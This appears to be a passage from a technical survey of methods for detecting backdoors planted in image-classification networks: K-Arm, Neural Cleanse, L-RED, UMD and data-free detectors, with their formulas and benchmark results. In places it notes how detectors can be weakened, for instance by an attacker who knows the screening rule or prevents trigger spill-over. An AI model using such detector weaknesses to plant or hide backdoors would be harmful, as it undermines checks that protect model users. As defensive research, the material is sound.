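K-Arm, the method Shen and his co-authors propose, repeatedly chooses which searches to continue. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must decide which arm to pull next. In K-Arm, each arm is a search. For a model with K classes, there are K arms for universal backdoors and K(K − 1) for source-specific ones, or K² in total.

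Pulling an arm means continuing its search until it finds a smaller pattern that still sends at least 99% of the images to the target class, or until it has run for ten passes over the images without success. K-Arm first pulls every arm twice. After that, it chooses a random arm 30% of the time and otherwise the arm with the highest score:

A = (S₁ − S)/t + β/S

S is the size of the arm's current pattern, S₁ is the size of the first pattern that worked, t is the time spent on the arm so far, and β is a constant set to 100,000. The published equation has S − S₁, which must be a mistake because it would give the lowest scores to the patterns that shrink fastest, the opposite of what the paper describes.

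The first term measures how quickly the pattern has shrunk, and the second favours patterns that are already small. If a pattern shrinks from 5,000 to 4,000 in 10 units of time, the first term is 100 and the second is 25, so speed matters more. If the same pattern is down to 250 after 100 units, the terms are 47.5 and 400, so size matters more. An attacked class that starts with a large pattern can therefore catch up if the pattern keeps shrinking, and the random choices give it another chance if its early progress is slow.

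K-Arm stops when it finds a small enough pattern or runs out of time. Because it leaves most searches unfinished, it lacks the full set of pattern sizes needed to estimate a null distribution. Instead, it raises an alarm if the smallest pattern is below a fixed size, which is 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet models. The K-Arm paper tests its settings on 40 TrojAI models already known to be clean or backdoored. A defender with a different kind of model would need reference models to choose a threshold, while the pairwise detector of Xiang et al. does not require reference models.

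### Screening out unlikely pairs

Pulling every arm twice takes a lot of compute when there are a million arms, so K-Arm first uses the model's logits to discard most arms. Logits are the raw class scores that a network produces before converting them into probabilities.

The screen relies on a side effect of poisoning. The model learns to respond to the trigger from the altered training images, but it also learns to weakly associate the target class with everything else in those images. The target's logit therefore tends to be fairly high even on clean images of the source classes.

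For universal backdoors, K-Arm keeps a target class if its logit is in the top quarter of all classes on at least 65% of the clean images. For a single source-target pair, the target's logit must be in the top quarter on at least 90% of the source-class images. The model classifies each clean image once, without back-propagation. On ImageNet, this filter reduced the 1,000 candidate target classes for universal backdoors to about 20.

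The screen also needs enough images to estimate these percentages. Suppose the target of a real attack is in the top quarter for 95% of all possible images of the source class. A defender with ten images has about a 9% chance of discarding the pair by bad luck, compared with about 1% for a defender with 100. An attacker who knows the screening rule can also weaken the screen.

### A symmetry test for natural features

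Two similar classes may also pass the screen, since a model usually gives "dog" a fairly high logit on a picture of a cat. The search may then find a natural backdoor that relies on real features of dogs.

K-Arm distinguishes such natural features from triggers by searching in both directions. If cats need only a small change to become dogs, dogs should need only a small change to become cats. A planted backdoor usually works in one direction, so the reverse search needs a much larger pattern. The score for a pair becomes a ratio:

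A(s, t) = score for s → t / score for t → s

A high ratio suggests a backdoor, and a ratio near one suggests two similar classes. In one clean TrojAI model, the patterns that moved two similar signs into each other's class were about equally small. In a backdoored model, a tiny pattern moved one class into another, but the reverse was much harder.

The test requires clean images of both classes and roughly doubles the time. It also relies on natural features working about equally well in both directions, which may not hold for every pair. Reese and colleagues describe another check for natural features, called Ex-Ray, which compares the network's internal responses instead of pattern sizes. It uses clean images to find which internal features distinguish the two classes, and treats a pattern as natural if it mostly changes those features. Adding Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by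 25%.

### Results on TrojAI and ImageNet

Shen et al. compared K-Arm with other detectors on 3,231 models from the first four TrojAI rounds. The baselines included ABS, which raises the activity of individual neurons to see whether any makes the model predict a particular class; TABOR, a version of Neural Cleanse with extra penalties on implausible triggers; and DLTND, a detector for defenders with little data. Each entry gives accuracy and average seconds per model.

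| Detector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 624 | over 30,000 | over 30,000 | over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse with a shortlist | 71%, 508 | 51%, 3,708 | 58%, 3,483 | 55%, 3,210 |
| ABS | 67%, 543 | 62%, 1,527 | 71%, 1,435 | 79%, 525 |
| TABOR | 80%, 1,142 | 55%, over 32,000 | 60%, over 30,000 | 60%, over 35,000 |
| DLTND | 85%, 1,110 | 60%, over 26,000 | 65%, over 29,000 | 65%, over 31,000 |
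| K-Arm | 90%, 276 | 76%, 1,957 | 79%, 1,740 | 82%, 1,624 |
| K-Arm with screening | – | 75%, 141 | 79%, 166 | 80%, 111 |
| K-Arm with screening and symmetry | – | 89%, 341 | 91%, 291 | 89%, 204 |

Several baseline results are poor. About half of the models in the full collection had backdoors, and the evaluation excluded those with photo-filter triggers, so a detector that labelled every model clean would have been right more than half the time.

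Screening made K-Arm about 13 times faster in rounds 2 to 4 and barely affected its accuracy. The symmetry test then raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. This suggests that natural features were a bigger problem than missing the true target. The paper also reports only 57% accuracy for Neural Cleanse when it ran every search, hardly better than with a shortlist, which supports the same conclusion. Running more searches to the end also produces more small natural patterns, and therefore more false alarms.

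K-Arm did about as well on the contest's hidden test models, which included photo-filter triggers. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.90 or 0.91 in each of the four rounds. It came first in two rounds and second in the other two, and took 201 to 290 seconds per model.

The savings were largest on ImageNet. For universal backdoors, K-Arm with screening took 224 seconds per model and classified all 14 models correctly, whereas Neural Cleanse took 61 hours per model and classified 71% correctly. For source-specific backdoors, K-Arm with screening and the symmetry test took a little over an hour per model and classified all 13 models correctly. ABS also classified every model correctly, but took 4.5 days per model on the source-specific backdoors. These perfect scores are less informative than the TrojAI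 results because they come from so few models.

### Scanners from 2025 and 2026

Reese and his co-authors consider trigger estimation arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI contests, even though it takes a lot of computation. It takes even more for object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture. The defender has to consider which object to attack and which of many overlapping boxes to change, as well as the target class. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner built for this task, uses a few clean images to select a few likely class pairs and drops unpromising boxes during the search. It finished in a few hundred seconds and averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models, compared with 61% for adapted image-classification scanners.

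Another way to reduce the work is to search without choosing a target class in advance. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pushes each clean image away from its own class and records which class it ends up in. If images of one class end up in the same other class unusually often, that pair is suspicious. Each image needs only one search, instead of one for every possible target class.

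On an RTX 3060 GPU, this took 0.53 seconds per image for a face-recognition model with 83 classes, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse. Skipping the 83 targets can explain only part of this speedup of about 470 times. The rest presumably comes from needing fewer steps. A second stage, which reconstructs the trigger more precisely, took 541 seconds per image, but the defender runs it only on suspicious classes. The second stage also requires the defender to train a second model on clean data.

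In seven tests, the fast first stage found between 83% and 99% of the attacked classes. Its overall accuracy was at least 90%, but that is the share of all classes judged correctly, and most classes are clean. On a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, 95% accuracy means about two classes are misjudged. All seven tests used backdoored models, so they did not measure how often the method would flag a clean model.

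*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger without back-propagation. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as moving the trigger or altering a pixel, keeping the change if the trigger becomes more effective on a small batch of clean images. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that make the trigger less effective, so that it does not get stuck. Each step needs only the model's class scores, so the method works on a model that the defender can query but not open. However, because it tries one change at a time, it will usually need many more steps than a gradient-based search, which can adjust every pixel at once.

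*CLIP-Inspector* still uses gradients but saves time by making only one pass per class. It correctly classified 47 of 50 models, but it searched only 50 candidate classes per model, and the true target was always among them. Without such a list, a defender would have to run 20 times as many searches on a model with 1,000 classes.

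## Pooling clean images across classes

Eight pictures per class are too few for pairwise estimation in a ten-class model. But for any suspected target class, the other nine classes supply 72 pictures, and pooled estimation uses them all in a single search. This works well against a backdoor that affects every class, but it often fails when the backdoor has only one or two source classes, unless the search identifies which classes' pictures to rely on.

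### One mask per target class

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the standard pooled method. It treats each class t in turn as the possible target, takes clean images x from all the other classes, and looks for one mask m and one pattern p that send nearly all of them to t. The search minimises

Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|

L is the training loss and |m| is the size of the mask. The weight λ controls how strongly the search favours a small mask. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the finished pattern still makes the model classify more than 99% of the images as t.

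If t is the true target of a universal backdoor, the attacker's own trigger is one solution, so the smallest mask should be no larger than the trigger. It may be much smaller. The search found a mask of size 14.7 on a traffic-sign model with a trigger of size 16, and one of size 171 on a face-recognition model with a trigger of size 576.

The result is one mask size per class, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that one extreme value barely affects:

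1. Find the median of the mask sizes.
2. Calculate how far each size is from the median.
3. Take the median of those distances, which is the MAD.
4. Divide each distance by 1.4826 × MAD to get an anomaly index.

If the mask sizes follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 puts the index in units of standard deviations. The method flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

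Suppose the ten sizes are 16, 40, 45, 48, 50, 52, 55, 58, 60 and 65. The median is 51 and the MAD is 6.5, so the class with size 16 has an index of 35/9.64 = 3.6, and the method flags it. The method would still flag that class if its size were 30, which gives an index of 2.2, although a mask of 30 does not look very unusual beside one of 40.

A threshold of 2 is low for a test on many classes. Xiang and colleagues point out in *UMD* that it suits a single value, but the defender looks at the most extreme of K values. A value drawn from a normal distribution has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the mean. The chance that at least one value does so is 21% with ten independent values and 63% with 43. Real mask sizes may not follow a normal distribution, and Wang and his co-authors had no false alarms on their own clean models, one of which had 1,283 classes. In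 the later tests for *UMD*, however, Neural Cleanse flagged four of ten clean CIFAR-10 models.

### The data and the backdoors in the original tests

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, covering handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. A defender can't tell from these results how many images the method needs, because Wang and colleagues ran the search on the models' own training sets, which for the digit model meant 60,000 images. They report similar results with test images, but the digit test set still has 10,000. Later experimenters have usually given Neural Cleanse 20 to 100 images per class.

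The outlier test also assumes that most classes are unattacked. Wang and his co-authors checked this by planting several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target. The test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes, or more than three of the ten digit classes, were targets. The searches still recovered the right triggers, and every attacked class still had a smaller mask than every unattacked one, but there were too many small masks for any of them to be an outlier.

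All of these backdoors were universal. Wang and his co-authors recognised that a "partial" backdoor, which works on only some source classes, would be harder to find, and suggested running the search for every pair of classes instead. This worked in their test on one digit-recognition model with a single attacked pair.

### What the all-classes assumption costs

Xiang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same 100 CIFAR-10 classifiers as their pairwise detector, with the same 100 clean images per class. They tried four versions: the default, one that measures the mask by its L2 norm, one with a smaller λ, and one that needs to move only 50% of the images instead of 80%. The table shows the share of backdoored classifiers each version detected and the share of clean ones it correctly passed.

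| Detector | Four pixels, one source class | Chessboard, one source class | Chessboard, nine source classes | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural Cleanse, default | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Neural Cleanse, L2 norm | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Neural Cleanse, smaller λ | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Neural Cleanse, half of the images | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

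Neural Cleanse had the easier task, because it only had to identify the target class, while the pairwise detector also had to identify a correct source class. But it was also at a disadvantage, because it looks for opaque patches and these triggers were additive. That mismatch cannot explain its poor results on the chessboard, because it caught every chessboard backdoor with nine source classes but only four of the 25 with one source class.

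The number of source classes matters because the pooled search has to move 80% of the pooled images to the target class. With nine non-target classes, a trigger that works on only one of them moves 11% of the images. The search then has to find another way to move most of the rest, and the resulting pattern is about as large as it would be without a backdoor. For some target classes in these tests, the search never reached 80%, so those classes had to be left out of the outlier test.

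For the default version, no threshold on the anomaly index separated the clean models from the models with a single-source chessboard, because the two groups' indices overlapped too much.

### Why triggers spill over to other classes

Collateral damage, in which a trigger also works on classes the attacker did not choose, makes the pooled search a little easier than one would expect from the 11%. Xiang and colleagues measured this on the 50 classifiers with one source class. They added the attacker's trigger to 1,000 test images from each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target, and many of the classifiers assigned a large share of these images to the target class. They saw the same effect in the experiments for *UMD*, where they planted ten backdoors with one source class each. For several class pairs that the attacker had not chosen, the trigger worked on more than 80%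 of the images.

The reason is the same as for the yellow square on stop signs. The training set has no correctly labelled pictures of other classes with the trigger, so the network can learn that a chessboard means "truck".

Spill-over is usually uneven, and Xiang and his co-authors think it is strongest for classes that resemble the source. This fits one group of classifiers in the *L-RED* experiments, where the source class was "plane" and the trigger spilled over most to birds and ships. Images of all three often have a plain blue background.

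Spill-over to other classes is rarely enough for the pooled search to succeed. If the trigger moved every image of the source class and half the images of the other eight, it would move 56% of the pool, well below 80%.

### L-RED: learning which classes to count

In *L-RED*, Xiang and colleagues keep the pooled images but let the search decide how much each class counts. For a suspected target t, let q_s(v) be the fraction of images from class s that the perturbation v sends to t. Each possible source class gets a weight w_s, and the problem becomes

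minimise ‖v‖ subject to Q = Σ w_s·q_s(v) ≥ π

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The authors set π to 0.9. With equal weights, this is ordinary pooled estimation. With all the weight on one class, it is pairwise estimation for that class. The defender does not know the source classes in advance, so the search has to find v and the weights together.

It alternates between them:

1. Start with v = 0 and equal weights.
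2. Move v a short, fixed distance in the direction that most increases the weighted average of log p(t | clip(x + v)), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target class.
3. Measure the fractions q_s and calculate Q with the current weights. If Q is at least π, stop.
4. Calculate new weights from the fractions, and go back to step 2.

The new weights come from a formula known as a softmax:

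w_s = exp(q_s/T) / Σ exp(q_c/T)

The sum runs over all possible source classes c, and T is a "temperature" that controls how evenly the formula spreads the weight. A high temperature gives nearly equal weights, and a temperature close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the class with the largest fraction.

The formula is the solution to a small optimisation problem of its own. With v fixed, the search chooses weights that maximise

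Σ w_s·q_s − T·Σ w_s·log w_s

The first sum is larger when more weight is on classes that are moving to the target, while the second term, T times the entropy of the weights, is larger when the weights are spread out. Because the weights must sum to 1, the derivative with respect to each w_s equals the same constant at the maximum. This gives log w_s = q_s/T plus a constant, so the weights are the softmax of q_s/T.

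The temperature itself follows from the progress of the search:

T = −log Q

At first, Q is close to zero, so T is large and the weights stay nearly equal. As Q approaches 0.9, T falls towards 0.1 and the weights concentrate, so the defender doesn't have to tune a cooling schedule. If no image has moved yet, Q is zero and the logarithm is undefined, so the search keeps the weights equal.

### The updates in numbers

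Suppose there are three possible source classes with equal weights, and after some steps the perturbation moves 60% of the images in the first class and 10% in each of the others. Then Q = (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.27 and T = −log 0.27 = 1.32. The three exponentials are 1.57, 1.08 and 1.08, so the new weights are 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. The perturbation moves six times as large a share of the first class as of each other class, but the first class's weight is less than one and a half times theirs.

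The table continues the example with invented fractions. The fractions stay constant from the third update onwards to show what happens to the weights once the perturbation stops changing.

| Update | Fractions moved | Q | T | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.42, 0.29, 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 |
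| 4 | 0.95, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.95, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |

Q is 0.93 with the last set of weights, so the search stops. Each update raises Q, which lowers the temperature and concentrates the weights further. Ordinary pooled estimation would still give (0.95 + 0.20 + 0.20)/3 = 0.45 and would have to keep enlarging the perturbation.

### Why the weights have to change slowly

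A simpler rule would give all the weight to the class with the largest fraction at each step. Xiang and colleagues explain that this fails because the class that leads early is often the wrong one. The first steps use images from every class, and any class may happen to take the lead. Once a class has all the weight, later steps use only its images, so it stays in the lead. If it is not a source class, the search ends with a large perturbation and misses the backdoor.

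Such accidents barely change the softmax weights. Suppose that one of nine possible source classes reaches 9% while the others are still at zero. Q is then 0.01 and T is 4.6, and the weight of the leading class rises from 0.111 to only 0.113.

The paper also reports an attempt to adjust the perturbation and the weights together by gradient ascent. The results depended heavily on the step size. With a small step size, the weights were still almost equal when the search stopped, while a large one gave too much weight to classes that were not sources. A defender could not tune the step size without knowing whether there was a backdoor.

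The constraint also means that a more thorough optimiser could make L-RED a worse detector. Q is a weighted average of the fractions, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The exact solution would therefore put all the weight on whichever class is easiest to move, and its perturbation would be the smallest of the pairwise perturbations for that target. With only a few images per class, that perturbation may be small for every target, attacked or not. L-RED's advantage must come from how the search proceeds, with all the classes influencing the perturbation until late on.

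### How far a few images per class can go

Pooling multiplies the number of images that one perturbation has to move. In the toy model of sample size, a perturbation that moves N images without a backdoor has a norm of at least 0.1 × √N, so 12 images from each of nine classes give the same bound as 108 images of one class.

| Model and clean images per class | Images in a pairwise search | Smallest perturbation | Images in a pooled search | Smallest perturbation |
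|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 12 images | 12 | 0.35 | 108 | 1.04 |
| 10 classes, 8 images | 8 | 0.28 | 72 | 0.85 |
| 10 classes, 2 images | 2 | 0.14 | 18 | 0.42 |
| 43 classes, 1 image | 1 | 0.10 | 42 | 0.65 |
| 100 classes, 1 image | 1 | 0.10 | 99 | 0.99 |

With 12 clean images per class, a pairwise search, which looks for a small perturbation that moves images from one class to another, can't detect a universal trigger of norm 0.6. A perturbation of norm 0.35 is enough to move all 12 images without the trigger. A pooled search looks for a single perturbation that moves images from many classes to the target. If the target hasn't been attacked, that perturbation needs a norm of 1.04, so the trigger is detectable because its norm is much smaller. Pooling helps more as the number of classes grows, and a model with 100 classes may need only one image of each.

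These figures assume equal weights. As L-RED's weights concentrate, the search behaves as if it had fewer images, so the real benefit is between the pairwise and pooled figures.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Like the pairwise detector, L-RED fits a Gamma distribution to the reciprocal norms and calculates a p-value for the largest. With ten classes, it has ten values and fits the distribution to the nine smallest. Unlike the pairwise detector, it treats those nine as a complete sample, which could produce more false alarms than the nominal 5%.

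Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 60 backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers and ten clean ones. Half of the backdoors used a "global" trigger, which changed one pixel in every 2-by-2 block of the image by 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The others used a "local" trigger, which changed a single 2-by-2 square in one colour channel by 50. For each type of trigger, ten classifiers had one source class, ten had three and ten had nine. The average attack success rate was between 91% and 97% in every group.

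They compared L-RED with the pairwise detector and with a pooled search whose weights stay equal. The pooled search makes the same assumption as Neural Cleanse but looks for additive triggers. Comparing L-RED with it shows what the learned weights contribute. A detection counted only if the method also identified the correct target class. Each entry is a number of classifiers out of ten.

| Detector | Images per class | Global: 1, 3, 9 sources | Local: 1, 3, 9 sources | Clean models passed |
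|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 8 | 5, 9, 7 | 2, 3, 3 | 7 |
| Pooled, equal weights | 8 | 2, 8, 10 | 2, 5, 10 | 10 |
| L-RED | 8 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| L-RED | 2 | 9, 10, 10 | 9, 8, 10 | 9 |

With equal weights, the pooled search caught all 20 backdoors that had nine source classes, 13 of the 20 that had three, and four of the 20 that had one. L-RED caught all 60 using the same images. The pairwise detector also flagged three of the ten clean models, which suggests that too few images per class can cause false alarms as well as missed backdoors.

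With two images per class, or 20 in total, L-RED detected 56 of the 60 backdoors and raised one false alarm on the ten clean models. All four missed backdoors had one or three source classes. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) for the detection rate runs from 84% to 97%. For the false alarm rate it runs from 2% to 40%, so the experiment gives only a very rough estimate of how often L-RED would flag a clean model. With eight images per class, L-RED raised no false alarms, but the interval still reaches 28%. These intervals apply only to similar models, because each trigger had a fixed target class and fixed sets of source classes.

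In the ten classifiers with a local trigger and one source class, L-RED learned to give that class, "plane", by far the largest average weight by the end of the search for the true target. Birds and ships, the two classes with the most spill-over, also received some weight.

With eight images per class, L-RED was no faster than the pairwise detector, as the formula for computing time predicts. Its average time per model ranged from 482 to 636 seconds across the groups, compared with 394 to 541 for the pairwise detector. With two images per class, L-RED took 129 to 169 seconds, which was 2.9 to 4.1 times faster than with eight.

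### One image per class

L-RED was also tested on four other datasets, with one backdoored and one clean classifier for each. The tests on German traffic signs (43 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes) used a single clean image per class.

| Dataset | p-value, backdoored model | p-value, clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | too small to compute | 0.300 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.0000008 | 0.331 |
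| German traffic signs | 0.000000003 | 0.152 |
| CIFAR-100 | too small to compute | 0.551 |

The p-values of the backdoored and clean models are far apart, and the method identified the right target class every time. It took less than three hours on the CIFAR-100 backdoor, while the pairwise detector would reportedly need several days.

However, both one-image tests used backdoors with many source classes. The traffic-sign trigger made the model classify 12 kinds of sign that tell drivers to slow down or stop as a 120 km/h speed limit, and the CIFAR-100 trigger had 15 source classes. A backdoor with one source class would be much harder to detect, because the defender would have only one picture on which the trigger was meant to work, and a small change can move almost any picture to another class even in a model without a backdoor.

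### Where L-RED has not been tried

These experiments all used small additive triggers. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding the same weights to a search for a mask and pattern, which would cover stickers and other visible patches, but they leave this for future work. The images were at most 32 by 32 pixels, and Xiang and colleagues assumed that the model had classified all the defender's images correctly.

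Pooling also leaves L-RED with few values for its null distribution, since a ten-class model gives ten instead of 90.

The evidence for L-RED comes from its inventors. *UMD*, which has the same lead author, compares five other detectors but not L-RED.

### When each source class has its own target

Pooling images by target class also assumes that there is only one target. But an attacker can use the same trigger to make a model classify cats as dogs, ships as trucks and horses as frogs. In an all-to-all backdoor, the most extreme case, each class has its own target, so every class is both a source and a target.

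An all-to-all backdoor defeats pooled estimation in two ways. First, when the defence searches for a trigger that targets "dog", the real trigger works only on cats and sends the ships and horses in the pool to other classes. Second, every class is a target, so there is no unattacked class to compare with. However, a ten-class model has 90 ordered pairs of source and target classes, and the backdoor uses only ten of them, so the other 80 can still serve as a baseline.

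For this reason, Xiang and colleagues return to pairwise estimation in *UMD*. Once they have measured how well each pair's pattern transfers to the others, they build a group of pairs that seem to share a trigger:

1. Start with the two pairs, from different source classes, between which a pattern transfers best.
2. Add the pair that gives the highest score, which is the lowest average transferability of any pair inside the group, minus the highest average transferability from the group to any pair outside it.
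3. Repeat until the group has as many pairs as the model has classes, and then keep whichever version of the group scored highest.

No two pairs in a group may share a source class, because one trigger cannot reliably send the same pictures to two targets. Without the second half of the score, the best group would usually be just the two pairs with the highest transferability between them, and the method would miss the rest.

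The method will find a group in a clean model too, so it checks whether the group's patterns are unusually small. It compares the median reciprocal size inside the group with the median outside, and divides the difference by 1.4826 times the MAD of the values outside. Because it uses the group's median, one natural backdoor cannot trigger a detection by itself. The threshold rises with the number of pairs, from about 3.2 for ten classes to about 4.0 for 43. Neural Cleanse always uses 2.

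The test used 280 backdoored models. Some backdoors were universal, some were all-to-all, and others used fewer pairs. The table gives the average detection rate across these types.

| Detector | Clean images per class | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 20 | 31% | 42% | 30% |
| Pairwise | 10 | 41% | 51% | 27% |
| K-Arm | 40 | 74% | 87% | 77% |
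| UMD | 10 for additive triggers, 20 for patches | 91% | 91% | 85% |

The experimenters set the threshold for K-Arm, the bandit method of Shen and colleagues, using models they knew to be clean, an advantage the other three methods did not have. K-Arm caught 90% to 100% of universal backdoors, at least as many as UMD. It caught 45% to 80% of all-to-all backdoors, compared with 95% to 100% for UMD.

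UMD is less reliable at identifying every attacked pair. When it detected an all-to-all backdoor, it found 98% of the pairs on average for CIFAR-10 but only 65% for the ten ImageNet classes. Natural backdoors between similar classes are the likely reason, according to the paper.

UMD detected eight out of ten backdoors that had only one source class and one target, even though the method needs a group of at least two pairs. Spill-over had made the trigger work on additional pairs, which completed the group. An attacker who prevented spill-over would probably be harder to catch.

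Because UMD goes back to pairs, it needs a longer search and more images per class than L-RED. On an RTX 2080 Ti, UMD took about 0.3 hours per model for CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours for traffic signs and 4.3 hours for the ten ImageNet classes, whose pictures are much larger. Xiang and his co-authors suggest that L-RED's weighted search could shorten this, but they did not test the combination. The search would need adapting, because L-RED returns one pattern per target class, while UMD's transferability test needs one for each pair.

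## Detection from one image per class, from noise, or from generated images

Pooling lets L-RED work with one image per class, but it still detects backdoors by the size of the patterns it finds. With few images, an unattacked class can have a small pattern too. Other methods check whether searches that start from different images keep finding the same shortcut. These methods need very few real images, and some use noise or generated images instead.

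### One pattern for all images, and one for each

In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020), Wang (not the Wang of Neural Cleanse), Zhang and colleagues run two kinds of search for each suspected target class k. Both use the mask-and-pattern form and favour small masks.

The shared search looks for one pattern that changes the predicted class of every image outside class k to any other class. The pattern must not change the predictions for images of class k. For each image outside class k, the single-image search finds a separate pattern that makes the model classify that image as class k.

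The rule about leaving class k alone ties the shared search to a particular target. Suppose the attacker's target is "truck". The trigger makes the model label all other pictures as trucks and doesn't change the label of trucks, so it is a solution for "truck". It is not a solution for "cat", because it would make the model label cats as trucks.

The detector then applies both patterns to each image and compares the network's internal response. It reads the activations r of the penultimate layer, the last layer before the class scores, and calculates their cosine similarity:

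s = r₁·r₂ / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

Here r₁ is the response to the image with the shared pattern, and r₂ is the response to the same image with its own pattern. The similarity is 1 if the two responses are proportional and 0 if they have no active features in common. If the median similarity for a class is above a threshold, the detector reports that class as a target.

In a backdoored model, both searches can use the attacker's shortcut, so both patterns activate the same features. In a clean model, the shared pattern tends to push each image into the nearest class, while the image's own pattern pushes it into class k, so the two patterns activate different features.

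This argument assumes that the single-image search will find the trigger, but a small change unrelated to the trigger can usually change the model's classification of a single image too. The method therefore depends on the trigger being easier to find than these other changes.

### Results with one to five images per class

The experiments covered 85 backdoored and 85 clean models across three architectures and three datasets. The detector used two images per class for traffic signs and five per class for CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet.

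| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, fixed threshold of 0.7 | 82 of 85 | 84 of 85 |
| Similarity, outlier test within the model | 74 of 85 | 67 of 85 |
| Neural Cleanse | 48 of 85 | 54 of 85 |

On CIFAR-10, one image per class was enough to rank most backdoored models above most clean ones, with an AUC of 0.96. The AUC rose to 0.98 with two images per class and 1 with five.

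The defender needs a threshold to turn a ranking into a decision. The outlier test in the middle row applies the same rule as Neural Cleanse to the suspect model's own values alone, and it raised 18 false alarms instead of one. The defender can get the better result only by knowing that 0.7 is a good threshold for the model being tested.

That value may not carry over to other models. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), points out that many networks have only non-negative activations in this layer, so the similarity cannot fall below 0, while in other networks it can be as low as −1. In clean CIFAR-10 models with two to ten classes, the average similarity generally fell as the number of classes rose. With only two classes, "any other class" and "class k" mean the same thing, so the two searches have the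 same goal and their results look alike even without a backdoor.

The shared search also assumes a universal backdoor. The method needs few images but many searches. With one image per class, a model with K classes requires K shared searches and K(K − 1) single-image searches.

### Starting from noise

Wang and Zhang's team also have a version that needs no real images. It relies on an earlier observation that some neurons in a backdoored network can respond unusually strongly, because training has taught the network to react to the trigger whatever else is in the picture. The detector looks for an input that produces such a response:

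1. Start from an image x of random noise.
2. Search for a mask m and a pattern p that maximise Σ wᵢ·rᵢ(x′) − λ·|m|, where x′ is the altered image and rᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the penultimate layer.
3. Measure how much the logit of each class rises between x and x′.
4. Average the rises over many starting images, and raise an alarm if the average for any class is above a threshold.

The weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and the search adjusts them along with the pattern. It shifts weight towards the neurons that respond most, so the defender does not need to know which neurons belong to the backdoor.

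The search has no target class. It makes the network respond strongly, and the defender then sees which class's score rises. The number of searches therefore depends on the number of starting images, not the number of classes, which avoids the main computational burden of pairwise estimation.

In one backdoored model, the target class's logit rose by at least 600 on each of ten images, whereas no logit in a clean model rose by more than 10. The patterns found in backdoored models often had the trigger's shape, though sometimes in a different place or colour, while those found in clean models looked like noise.

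In tests on ten backdoored and ten clean models, the AUC was 0.99 when the search started from noise, about the same as when it started from real images. The method reached an AUC of 0.92 on 40 models, half of them backdoored with a "clean-label" attack, in which the attacker subtly alters training images but keeps their correct labels.

Both detectors did worse when the backdoor itself was less reliable. The experimenters varied this by changing the share of training images they poisoned.

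| Training images poisoned | Attack success rate | AUC with a few images | AUC with no images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

### A much worse result in a later test

*FreeEagle* (2023), which introduces a competing data-free detector, tested the noise method on a wider range of backdoors. The table shows the share of backdoored models it detected, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. A blended trigger is a faint pattern over the image.

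| Dataset and network | Universal: patch, blended, filter | Source-specific: patch, blended, filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 76%, 32%, 90% | 18%, 23%, 38% |
| German traffic signs, GoogLeNet | 23%, 8%, 31% | 19%, 17%, 28% |
| Handwritten digits, seven-layer network | 5%, 23%, 0% | 4%, 9%, 3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 1%, 3% |

On CIFAR-10 the method detected almost nothing, although the original paper reported an AUC of 0.99 on the same dataset. The difference is probably due to the network, since the original paper illustrates the method with ResNet-50 models and the method also did best on ResNet-50 in the later test. *FreeEagle* concludes that the method does not generalise well to small models.

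The low figures for source-specific backdoors are less surprising. The method looks for a pattern that produces a strong response whatever else is in the image, but a source-specific trigger is meant to work only alongside features of its source class, which random noise lacks.

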